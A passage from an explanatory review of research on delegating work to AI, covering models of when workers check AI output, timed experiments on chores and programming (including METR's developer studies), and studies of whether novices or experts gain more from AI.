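The problem arises because a wrong result matters less to the worker than to the employer. If it mattered equally to both, delegating without checking would save the worker 2.5 and lose them 2.6, and checking would add too little to make up the difference, so they would do the task by hand. Huang and colleagues point out that when worker and employer have the same payoffs, AI cannot lower quality, because the worker can always ignore it. The model therefore applies best to employees. A self-employed person with the same numbers might also accept a lower success rate in exchange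 for less work, but they would be making that trade for themselves.

An employer who can observe checking could pay for it directly. In one variant of the paper's model, the worker earns 0.2 for each unit of checking effort. For the worker whose task costs 2.5 by hand, this lowers the skill needed to make checking worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14, but the worker with *a* = 0.1 still doesn't check.

Misjudging how often the AI succeeds makes results worse. Suppose a worker has a checking skill of 0.1 but is fast, so the task takes them only 1 unit by hand. They do best by working by hand, because delegating would save 1 unit and lose 1.4. If they wrongly believe that the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, they delegate, and their success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent. Time pressure has a similar effect, because a worker who has no time to do the task by hand and cannot check well has little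 choice but to delegate without checking.

### Why behaviour jumps

The worker's payoff is linear in *d*. If delegating is even slightly better than working by hand, it is better on every task, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing.

When the fast worker in the earlier example knows the AI's true success rate, they do everything by hand if their checking skill is below 0.352. Just above that level, they slightly prefer to delegate every task and check with an effort of 0.75. Their success rate then drops from 75 to 74 percent, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 7.0. The small improvement in checking skill makes the results slightly worse because the worker starts delegating before they can check well enough to make up for the AI's errors.

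The change from unchecked to checked delegation is less abrupt. In the paper's main example, a worker with a task cost of 2.5 starts checking at a skill of 0.18, and checking effort then rises quickly from zero as skill increases. Effort can jump in two of the paper's variants, where a brief glance either catches almost nothing or takes a lot of effort, so the worker has to check properly or not at all. Checking a long contract probably resembles these variants more than checking a sum does.

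Real people don't usually delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of *d*, some workers delegate part of their tasks and the jump becomes a gradual change. The gains and losses remain but are smaller for those workers.

### Who moves up and who moves down

The paper proves that, for a worker of any given speed, there is a level of checking skill above which AI raises the employer's payoff. Below that level, AI lowers the payoff, or leaves it unchanged if the worker keeps working by hand. The proof assumes that the employer's stake in correct results is large enough relative to the effort costs it bears, and that better checkers notice more errors even if they put in less effort.

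A second theorem adds a minimum standard, which the example sets at an employer's payoff of 6.4. AI can reverse which of two workers meets this standard if they differ in checking skill. By hand, the slower worker takes 4 units to do the task and misses the standard with a payoff of 6.3, while the faster worker takes 2.5 units and meets it with 6.75. With AI, the slower worker's payoff rises to 8.1 if their checking skill is 1, while the faster worker's falls to 4.9 if theirs is 0.1.

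Better AI can also lower quality. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent. The fast worker with a checking skill of 0.1 used to work by hand and got 75 percent of tasks right. If they delegate now, the loss from extra errors is only 0.7 and the saving is 1, so they switch, and their success rate falls to 70 percent. The worker whose task costs 2.5 was already delegating, so their success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent. An employer who introduces a better model may therefore see quality rise in one team and fall in another.

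Huang and colleagues also ask whether a worker below the standard should get faster or get better at checking. Getting better at checking is usually the better choice, but this assumes that a unit of either skill costs the same to acquire. The units are arbitrary, so the result is hard to apply to a real training budget.

### One clinician's chest X-rays

The paper shows how to estimate the model's quantities from a dataset in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI. The worked example uses one clinician's readings of 38 cases. A case counts as a success only if all 14 findings match the experts' labels.

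The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with AI in 39.5 percent. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, and the paper calculates that the clinician noticed about 9 percent of the AI's errors. But these percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 successes out of 38 cases, so the estimate of checking skill depends on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician with AI.

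The time saving is also doubtful. On average the clinician took longer with AI than without it. Huang and colleagues argue that part of the recorded time went into operating the software, and they subtract an estimate of it only from the time with AI. After this adjustment, AI appears to cut the cost of a case from 172.5 to 116.8. They also leave out cases in which a clinician seems to have overruled a correct AI answer, about 5 percent of the total, because the model doesn't allow for that mistake. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the model.

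### How much depends on the assumptions

Huang and colleagues say they chose the example's values to make the effects visible. The example therefore shows that rational people can produce worse work with AI, but not how often they do.

The assumption of fixed success rates matters a great deal, because knowing when to delegate can make up for weak checking skill. The gains and losses persist in a version of the paper's model where tasks vary in difficulty, but in that version the AI is never more reliable than the worker at any level of difficulty. Suppose instead that the AI succeeds at 90 percent of one kind of task and 40 percent of another, that both are equally common, and that the worker knows which is which. The AI's average is still 65 percent. The worker with *a* = 0.1 and a cost of 2.5 would now delegate the first kind unchecked and do the second by hand. Their success rate would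 rise from 75 to 82.5 percent, although they still couldn't spot an error.

The model may also overstate how well good checkers do, because it assumes that a worker who redoes a task has the usual 75 percent chance of success. Tasks the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too. If a worker succeeds at 75 percent of all tasks but only half of those the AI gets wrong, a worker with *a* = 1 still prefers to delegate, but succeeds only 73 percent of the time, less often than by hand. On the other hand, workers can often keep most of a faulty result and fix the rest. Huang and colleagues try reducing the effort of repairs by 20 percent and find almost no difference, but some repairs, such as deleting a duplicate row, take far less effort than that.

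Finally, the model assumes that workers neither learn nor forget. A worker who delegates every task gets no more practice at doing the work, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. They might also become better at checking as they see where the AI goes wrong. Over several years, these two effects could easily matter more than the choices the model describes.

### Novices, and AI that outperforms the worker

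The worker whom AI makes worse in this model does the task well by hand but is poor at spotting the AI's errors, so they are not a novice. The expertise claim usually rests on the assumption that these two skills go together, but in the model they are separate.

With the cost still at 2.5, a novice who succeeds only 30 percent of the time by hand would succeed 65 percent of the time by delegating without checking. A checking skill of 1 would raise that only to 66 percent, because the novice usually fails when redoing the task, so noticing an error helps little. Noticing every error would raise it to about 76 percent, compared with 91 percent under the same condition for a worker who succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand. The model therefore supports the view that novices gain a lot from AI, but it also shows why the ability to repair errors matters as much as the ability to notice them.

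The theorems assume that the worker was at least breaking even before AI arrived, so they don't strictly cover this novice. At a cost of 2.5, breaking even takes a success rate of about 61 percent. Without AI, the novice succeeds only 30 percent of the time and would do better to turn the task down. If a colleague with a 75 percent success rate would then have done it, the novice's use of AI lowers the success rate by ten points instead of raising it by 35. *The verification divide*, an online training module, uses the model to explain a Kenyan experiment in which an AI adviser hurt weaker business owners, but in the model, a worker's low success rate without AI doesn't cause losses.

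The results also change when the AI becomes more reliable than the worker. The table shows success rates for two workers who each get 75 percent right by hand at a cost of 2.5.

| AI success rate | Worker with *a* = 0.1 | Worker with *a* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

Once the AI succeeds more than 75 percent of the time, delegating unchecked no longer lowers anyone's success rate, and the gap between the workers shrinks. It closes at about 94 percent, because the better checker stops checking too. With the AI at 95 percent, the employer would still want a checking effort of 0.75, which would catch 60 percent of the remaining errors and raise the success rate to 97 percent.

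*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays only for accuracy, the cost of getting people to check the AI's work grows without limit as the AI improves. A bonus for correct results rewards checking only when there is an error to find, so the bonus has to double each time the error rate halves to motivate the same effort.

### Checking as the scarce input

Huang and colleagues model one worker and one task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a related argument about the whole economy. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and data accumulate, while the cost of checking depends on people:

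cost of checking = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. It ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience makes results easier to check because an expert can often foresee how they will turn out.

A company can use AI safely on a task if the AI costs less than a person and the company can afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of tasks where AI is cheaper to grow faster than the number companies can afford to check. Companies may then use AI on tasks they can't afford to check, since they keep the savings and other people bear much of the damage from errors. In Huang and colleagues' model, too, whoever decides how much to check doesn't bear all the damage.

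Someone skilled enough to judge one agent's work still can't judge the work of a hundred agents at once, because checking takes time. If checking a result takes 15 minutes, a person who checks for six hours a day gets through 24 results, however many the agents produce.

The supply of skilled checkers may also shrink. In the model, people gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and lose some of it over time. In the simplest case, if AI takes over half the routine work and no extra practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and, at the same wage, the cost of checking doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini told Murray that "the ladder is breaking". The article also mentions research that found employment fell by around 16 percent among younger workers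 in jobs exposed to AI. This finding concerns entry-level jobs and doesn't measure anyone's ability to check. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost work with simulated practice, but concede that any task a simulation could reproduce perfectly could also be automated.

The main objection is that checking can become easy too. Catalini and colleagues accept this for work such as mathematical proofs and protein folding, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI reached it. But their model counts a check as human checking only until someone turns it into a measurement. Once a software test can do the job, the check counts as machine work. Human checking is therefore scarce partly by definition, because it is whatever machines can't yet do. The theory doesn't establish how much that is, and if tests and reconciliations cover most of what a company cares about,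 the bottleneck could be small.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors. Their model represents this with a penalty, which they assume is large but don't estimate. There is some evidence for the concern, since AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's freelance work and missed omissions in clinical notes. Still, a second AI that catches half of the errors saves human time, as long as people don't treat its approval as final.

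Checking will probably become much scarcer for some tasks than for others. A worker can check a sales table against a ledger total, but has nothing similar for a corporate strategy, which may take years to fail.

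## Timed experiments on everyday tasks and software work

Most of the task times in the break-even examples so far were invented. Researchers can get real ones by timing people at work, preferably in a randomized experiment, where chance decides who gets AI or which tasks they may use it for. A clear difference in time between the groups is then probably due to AI, and not to the kinds of people who usually choose to use it or the kinds of tasks they choose to use it for.

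Researchers have run timed experiments on chores that take a minute or two and on programming tasks that take experienced people about two hours. In both, people expected AI to save much more time than it did.

### Tasks that take a minute or two

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with a total of 2,691 people. They wrote twelve kinds of task that take less than five minutes without AI, each with an easy and a difficult version. One easy task was to add 27 and 56, and its difficult version had seven numbers. Other tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, summarising a short text and thanking someone for coming to a birthday party.

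The second study gives the best evidence on speed. 1,001 people did four tasks each and were randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o, through a chat window on the same page. A hidden timer recorded how long they took. A separate group of 600 people read the tasks and predicted how long they would take with and without help.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
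| Predicted, all tasks | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured, all tasks | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Measured, easy versions | 60.2 seconds | 70.2 seconds | −10.0 seconds |

People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but working with AI took twice as long as they predicted. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough that it could be due to chance, though the loss of 10 seconds on the easy versions is less likely to be. If the easy and difficult versions were equally common, these averages imply that AI saved about 25 seconds on the difficult ones, or a fifth of the time.

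Writing the prompt took up most of the time with AI, averaging 48.7 seconds, compared with 37.6 for dealing with the answer. Yu and colleagues also count the model's response time as part of the total, but they give no figure for it. The other two parts already add up to the full 86 seconds, so one of them must include the wait, probably the time for dealing with the answer. In the break-even formula, *W* alone was more than half of *H*, so the AI would have had to succeed more than half the time just to make up for the time spent prompting.

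Participants copied 41 percent of the prompts straight from the task instructions. Those who copied took an estimated 66.2 seconds, compared with 102.0 for those who wrote their own prompts. Participants chose whether to copy, so other differences may explain part of this gap. Some who wrote their own prompts had already done most of the work. One wrote a summary of the story and then asked the AI what it thought, and another asked whether Simone Biles was an Olympic medallist, which suggests that they had an answer in mind.

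The experiment probably makes delegation look faster than it is, because office workers rarely have a finished set of instructions to paste. However, everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt per task, even to add 27 and 56, so the 7.5 seconds are what people save if they use AI for everything. Someone who used it only where it helps would save more.

AI clearly helped with six of the 24 tasks and clearly slowed people down on five. It saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence review of a water bottle, 81 on tidying up a rambling paragraph and 31 on adding seven numbers. It added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make, and 31 to naming a medallist. This is roughly what the formula predicts. Sending a prompt takes time however small the task is, so a person who could type the answer in one word has almost no time to save.

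These times don't reflect the effect of errors, because the researchers removed wrong and careless answers before comparing the groups. They removed 4.7 percent of answers without AI and 2.3 percent with it. Because errors were rare and GPT-4o could already do the tasks, a more capable model would barely change the result. Getting the question into the chat window and the answer out of it slowed people down. An assistant built into an email program already has access to the text, so it might well save time on the same tasks.

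Participants found the work less effortful with AI, rating it 1.74 on a seven-point scale of effort, compared with 2.36 without AI. The difference was smaller than people had predicted, but it may still be reasonable to use AI for small chores because it is less tiring, even if it saves no time.

### How using AI leads to more use

In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks and could use the chatbot whenever they liked. They used it for 47 percent of all tasks and 38 percent of the easy ones. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. People who used it were not significantly faster than those who didn't.

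Yu and colleagues described the same tasks to the prediction group and asked how they would prefer to do them. People chose AI for only 33 percent of all tasks and 20 percent of the easy ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. That may be true, but someone can prefer to work alone and still use a chatbot placed under the answer box, without having misjudged how much they use AI.

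The third study tested whether experience corrects people's expectations. Its 592 participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks with AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. They all then did two easy tasks, with the choice of using AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. The group that started alone did not clearly differ from the questionnaire group, so the gap came from starting with AI.

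Experience with AI also made people's judgement worse. Participants who had started with AI agreed less strongly that doing the easy tasks alone was faster, although people who chose AI for those tasks took about 7 seconds longer than people who didn't. The comparison of times is weaker evidence, because slower people may have been more likely to choose AI.

Yu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people use AI, overrate it more and use it again. Their experiment covers only the first few minutes of such a loop, and inertia could also explain what happened. One participant said they used the chatbot for the later tasks because they were "already using" it, an effect that might be gone by the next morning.

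All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had no use for a water-bottle review and nothing to lose if it was bad. At work they might have read the AI's answers more carefully, which takes longer, or put more effort into doing the tasks themselves. It's hard to say which would matter more. The study is good evidence that people misjudge AI on trivial tasks, but it has little bearing on tasks that take hours.

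### Experienced programmers in early 2025

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed much longer tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

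The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They finished each task by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that another member of the project usually reviews. The time they recorded included any corrections they made after the review.

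This design addresses several weaknesses of earlier research. Some earlier experiments had programmers build something small and standard from scratch, which is where AI does best. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done. Here the programmers had defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Finished work had to meet the project's standards in review, and the measured time included repairs made after review.

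The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task. The confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2 to 39 percent longer, so AI probably did slow the programmers down, but the effect may have been very small.

The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but by chance the tasks done with AI were somewhat harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Correcting for this reduces the difference to the 19 percent.

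### Where the programmers' time went

The programmers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled what they were doing in 143 hours of video, at intervals of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 74 tasks to compare. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle slightly more.

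Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of the programmers' time, and waiting took 4 percent. For a task that takes two hours by hand and 143 minutes with AI, that would be 13 minutes of reviewing and 6 of waiting. Without any reviewing, the task would still have taken 130 minutes, 10 more than by hand, so these figures don't support Yuvaraj's argument that checking uses up whatever time AI saves. But the 13 minutes probably understate the time spent checking, since programmers also check code by running and testing it, which the researchers labelled separately.

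Much of the remaining time loss came from failed attempts. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI code, so the success rate in the break-even formula was probably even lower. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the changes and solved it by hand.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

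Four of the five likely causes correspond to terms in the break-even formula. The programmers knew their projects very well, which made *H* small. They lost more time on familiar kinds of task, and several said that AI helped most where they were beginners. One, who was using a version-control feature for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. The size and complexity of the projects, the AI's general unreliability, and unwritten knowledge all lowered *P*. For example, a programmer may know that an odd-looking line of code has to stay because older data depends on it. Programmers can put such knowledge in the prompt, but that raises *W*, and they may not think of it until the AI has deleted the line.

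The fifth likely cause is over-optimism. The programmers didn't know that AI was slowing them down. If they had, they could have stopped using it, and should then have been not much slower than when they weren't allowed to use it.

The researchers ruled out some explanations for the slowdown. Forbidden AI use was rare, with only three cases in 54 recordings. The unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown either, because programmers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with it. It is less clear whether programmers were slower because they did more than the task required when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, but this could be due to chance, and more code doesn't always mean more work done. Some also found working with AI less tiring, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier, like the participants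 who did the short chores. All these comparisons divide 16 people into smaller groups, and the paper treats the results as suggestive.

Willison (2025) suspected that the programmers were still learning. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one person with over 50 hours of practice did work faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that some earlier experiments had found gains among people with no more practice, so inexperience can't explain why the results differ. Rush also pointed out that programmers with a lot of AI experience might have become worse at working without it, the loss of skill that concerned Bainbridge. The measured benefit of AI would then grow even if AI was no more useful.

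The experiment supports the claim that delegating can take more time than it saves, at least for experts doing familiar work with an unreliable AI. It included no novices, so it can't show whether they would have fared better or worse. The quality of the pull requests was similar with and without AI, so the experts apparently caught and fixed most of the AI's mistakes, and the time this took is part of why they were slower.

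### Expected and measured savings

After finishing their tasks, the programmers still believed that AI had helped, and estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, with a small payment for accuracy, and their forecasts were further off than the programmers'.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in time | Measured change |
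| --- | --- | --- |
| General public, short tasks | 56% less | 8% less |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less | 19% more |
| Programmers, after the tasks | 20% less | 19% more |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 19% more |
| Economists | 39% less | 19% more |

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long those tasks took, and the public's estimates for working alone were close to right. In Yu and colleagues' study, almost all the error came from estimates for working with AI. People expected human help to save much less time, only about 11 seconds when the helper was another participant described as highly intelligent.

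One explanation is that people picture the answer appearing and leave out the prompting and checking. Glyph's comparison with a slot machine would explain why the programmers' opinion barely changed after weeks of use, since a few impressive successes are easier to remember than many small losses of time. Work that takes less effort may also feel faster. Neither experiment tested these explanations against each other.

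Someone's impression that AI saves them time is weak evidence that it does. But subtracting a standard amount from every such impression would be a mistake. The gap between perceived and measured time savings was 48 seconds per task in one experiment and about 40 percentage points in the other, and there is no reason to expect the same gap with better tools or different work.

### Why the next experiment went wrong

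AI has changed a lot since early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when programming agents such as Claude Code were becoming popular. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on that experiment, which included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks.

| Experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
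| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

On these numbers alone, AI went from slowing programmers down to probably speeding them up a little, although the confidence intervals for both later estimates include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped people up more than before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

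The main problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be so painful.

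Leaving one task out of an experiment can hide a large time saving. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47 percent. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

Refusals therefore make AI look less useful than it is, as long as AI saves more time on the tasks people hold back than on the ones they submit. People may misjudge which tasks those are, since the programmers in the first experiment were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. But they only need to know which tasks AI saves more time on, even if they misjudge how much, and a programmer who expects to save 18 hours on a task is unlikely to be wrong that it is one of them.

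METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were taking longest, this would also hide some of the benefit of AI.

Other problems could push the result either way. Some programmers said the quality of their code, or how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Some had started choosing tasks that suited the agents. An agent may do such a task ten times as fast as a person, but it saves no time if the programmer would never have done the task by hand. METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound on the true effect. That seems right if we consider only the refusals, but less certain given these other problems.

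The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster doesn't measure how much AI improved, because only ten of the original 16 programmers came back, and by then they had more practice and submitted different tasks. Oddly, the new recruits gained less, even though their projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI was likely to do better according to the first paper. But the confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

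### Comparing one model with another

One way to avoid refusals is to give every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model (training it further for a particular purpose). They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time.

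People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speed-up. There was only one task, so participants could not hold any back, and everyone could use AI.

But the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves. If an unaided researcher would have needed 16 hours to reach the same result, Opus 4.6 doubles their speed and Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If they would have needed only four hours, both models slow them down, though Fable 5 does so less. The second case seems unlikely with models this capable, but the pilot's results fit both cases equally well.

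The task also suits delegation unusually well because the result is easy to check. A person only has to time the script and confirm that it still trains the model properly. A better model might save less time on a legal brief or a market analysis, where checking takes much longer, or it might save more if its work needs fewer repairs. One task can't settle this, and METR presents the pilot as a trial of the method.

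### When several agents run at once

METR also found that the time a task takes has become hard to define, and giving everybody AI doesn't solve this problem. Some programmers in the second experiment worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken them.

Suppose a programmer has three tasks that each take an hour by hand. They spend 10 minutes writing a prompt for the first, start an agent, and do the same for the other two. Each agent runs for an hour, and each result takes 15 minutes to check. The programmer finishes checking the third result 115 minutes after starting, with 40 minutes free in the middle for other work.

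| What the programmer counts | Time per task | Compared with an hour by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From starting a task to finishing it | 90 minutes | 50% more |
| Total time divided by three | 38 minutes | 36% less |
| Prompting and checking only | 25 minutes | 58% less |

All three rows describe the same two hours. Participants in an experiment who are asked how long each task took could give any of these figures, depending on how they understand the question. Even the last row leaves out the effort of switching between jobs.

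The programmer might also spend the 40 free minutes on a task randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment compares tasks with AI to tasks without it as if they were separate, but the programmer was only free to do this one because the agents were doing the others. If it takes longer because the programmer keeps stopping to check on the agents, the extra time is counted as time spent working without AI, even though AI caused the delay.

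An experimenter could instead assign each person to work with or without AI for several weeks, and compare how much they get done. METR has considered this, but expects even more refusals, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely. Such an experiment also needs many more people to detect the same effect, because people work at very different speeds. Somebody would also have to judge the value of each person's work, since people with several agents choose different tasks from people with none.

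Counting only active human time, as in the pilot, works better for a single task. It measures how much attention the task needs, but not what the person could do with the attention they save, which may be most of the benefit of running several agents.

In July 2026, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to measure accurately how much AI helps researchers by comparing their work with and without it. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI makes respondents three times as fast. METR has also used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to look for an upper limit on the gains.

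## Experiments on whether beginners or experts gain more

METR's first experiment included no novices, but other studies have compared weaker and stronger workers. In the best-known early ones, weaker workers gained the most from AI. Later studies found exceptions, including an experiment in Kenya in which AI advice left the weaker business owners worse off.

### Customer support and office writing

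In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents got the assistant at different times, and the researchers compared those who had it with those still waiting. Because this was not a randomized experiment, the comparison is fair only if the order in which agents got the assistant was unrelated to how their work would have changed without it.

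*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports the main results. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30 percent. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The developers had trained the assistant on conversations by the company's top performers. It therefore gave beginners their best colleagues' methods, while those colleagues had little to learn from it. Agents seem to have learned some of these methods, because they kept part of their gains when the assistant was down.

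Noy and Zhang (2023) ran a randomized experiment on office writing, such as press releases and short reports, with 453 college-educated professionals. Half of them could use ChatGPT for their second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised the scores graders gave by 18 percent. People who had done badly on the first task gained the most. *Verified, not generated* mentions a similar result from online retail, where inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones.

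These studies are good evidence that AI can help weaker workers more than stronger ones, at least with short tasks where its suggestions are usually sound. Workers also tend to find out within minutes that they sent a customer a bad reply, when the customer writes back that the problem is still there.

### Consultants on two kinds of task

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested what happens when the AI's suggestions are wrong. They ran a randomized experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. Each consultant first did a task without AI, then did a similar task either without AI again, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training material on how to prompt it.

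About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps that ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these steps well. The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet that looked complete, but a file of interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant only pasted in the instructions and files.

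| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe task, quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task, steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task, time to reach the last step | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand task, correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task, time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task, coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

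On the shoe task, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more than those in the top half, though both groups improved. Part of this difference is probably regression to the mean. Some people in the bottom half had done worse than usual on the first task and would have improved on the next one even without AI. The published comparison includes only people who had AI, so it can't separate this from the effect of the AI. Across all participants, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe task. AI may have weakened that link, since two-thirds of them were using it, but a single short task is also a rough measure of skill.

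The brand task results are harder to reconcile with the idea that expertise protects people. Most of these consultants could solve the task unaided, so they were experts at it, yet those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The training may have reduced accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues' model predicts such losses for people who do good work by hand but check AI output poorly.

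The AI saved 7 to 12 minutes per person, but dividing the time by the share of correct answers gives about 44 minutes per correct answer in all three groups. Consultants with AI therefore produced right answers at about the same rate as those without it, and produced wrong answers faster. This comparison doesn't include any damage a wrong recommendation does.

Even among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those who used AI wrote recommendations that seemed more coherent and persuasive to graders who didn't know the right answer. Experiments that grade writing without checking its content may therefore make AI look more helpful than it is.

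The brand task can't show how often AI misleads people, because it was a single task designed so that GPT-4 would fail. Current models could probably solve it. The average loss also doesn't show whether AI hurt weaker consultants more. Newer employees were 12 points less likely to get the right answer, but that figure combines people with and without AI.

### Kenyan business owners

Otis and colleagues (2026) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor to ask for advice. The mentor had no detectable effect on average, but it helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and hurt those whose businesses were doing badly.

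According to *Verified, not generated*, both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. This fits the expertise claim well, because an owner with poor judgement may spend money on a bad suggestion that one with good judgement can ignore.

The weaker owners may also have judged the advice as well as the stronger ones but had businesses it didn't suit. If the mentor tells two shop owners to advertise, the one with a full stockroom may gain customers, while the one with little to sell may lose the cost of the advertisement. An owner who foresaw that loss could have avoided it, so the two explanations overlap. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because training in how to judge AI output wouldn't give the second owner more to sell.

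Business owners also take longer than support agents to find out whether advice was good. An agent sees the customer's reply at once, but sales can rise or fall for many reasons over several months, so an owner may follow bad advice for a long time before noticing.

### Writing articles outside one's own field

The consultants and business owners were doing their own jobs, but an experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology firm, tested whether AI can help people do someone else's. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) describes how 78 employees planned and wrote an article for the company's website. Some were writers who did this regularly. Others were marketing specialists from the same department, who knew roughly what the writers did but had never written an article. The rest were software developers and data scientists with no background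 in marketing or writing. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5.

| | Writers | Marketers | Technologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 12 | 26 | 40 |
| Plan without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Plan with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

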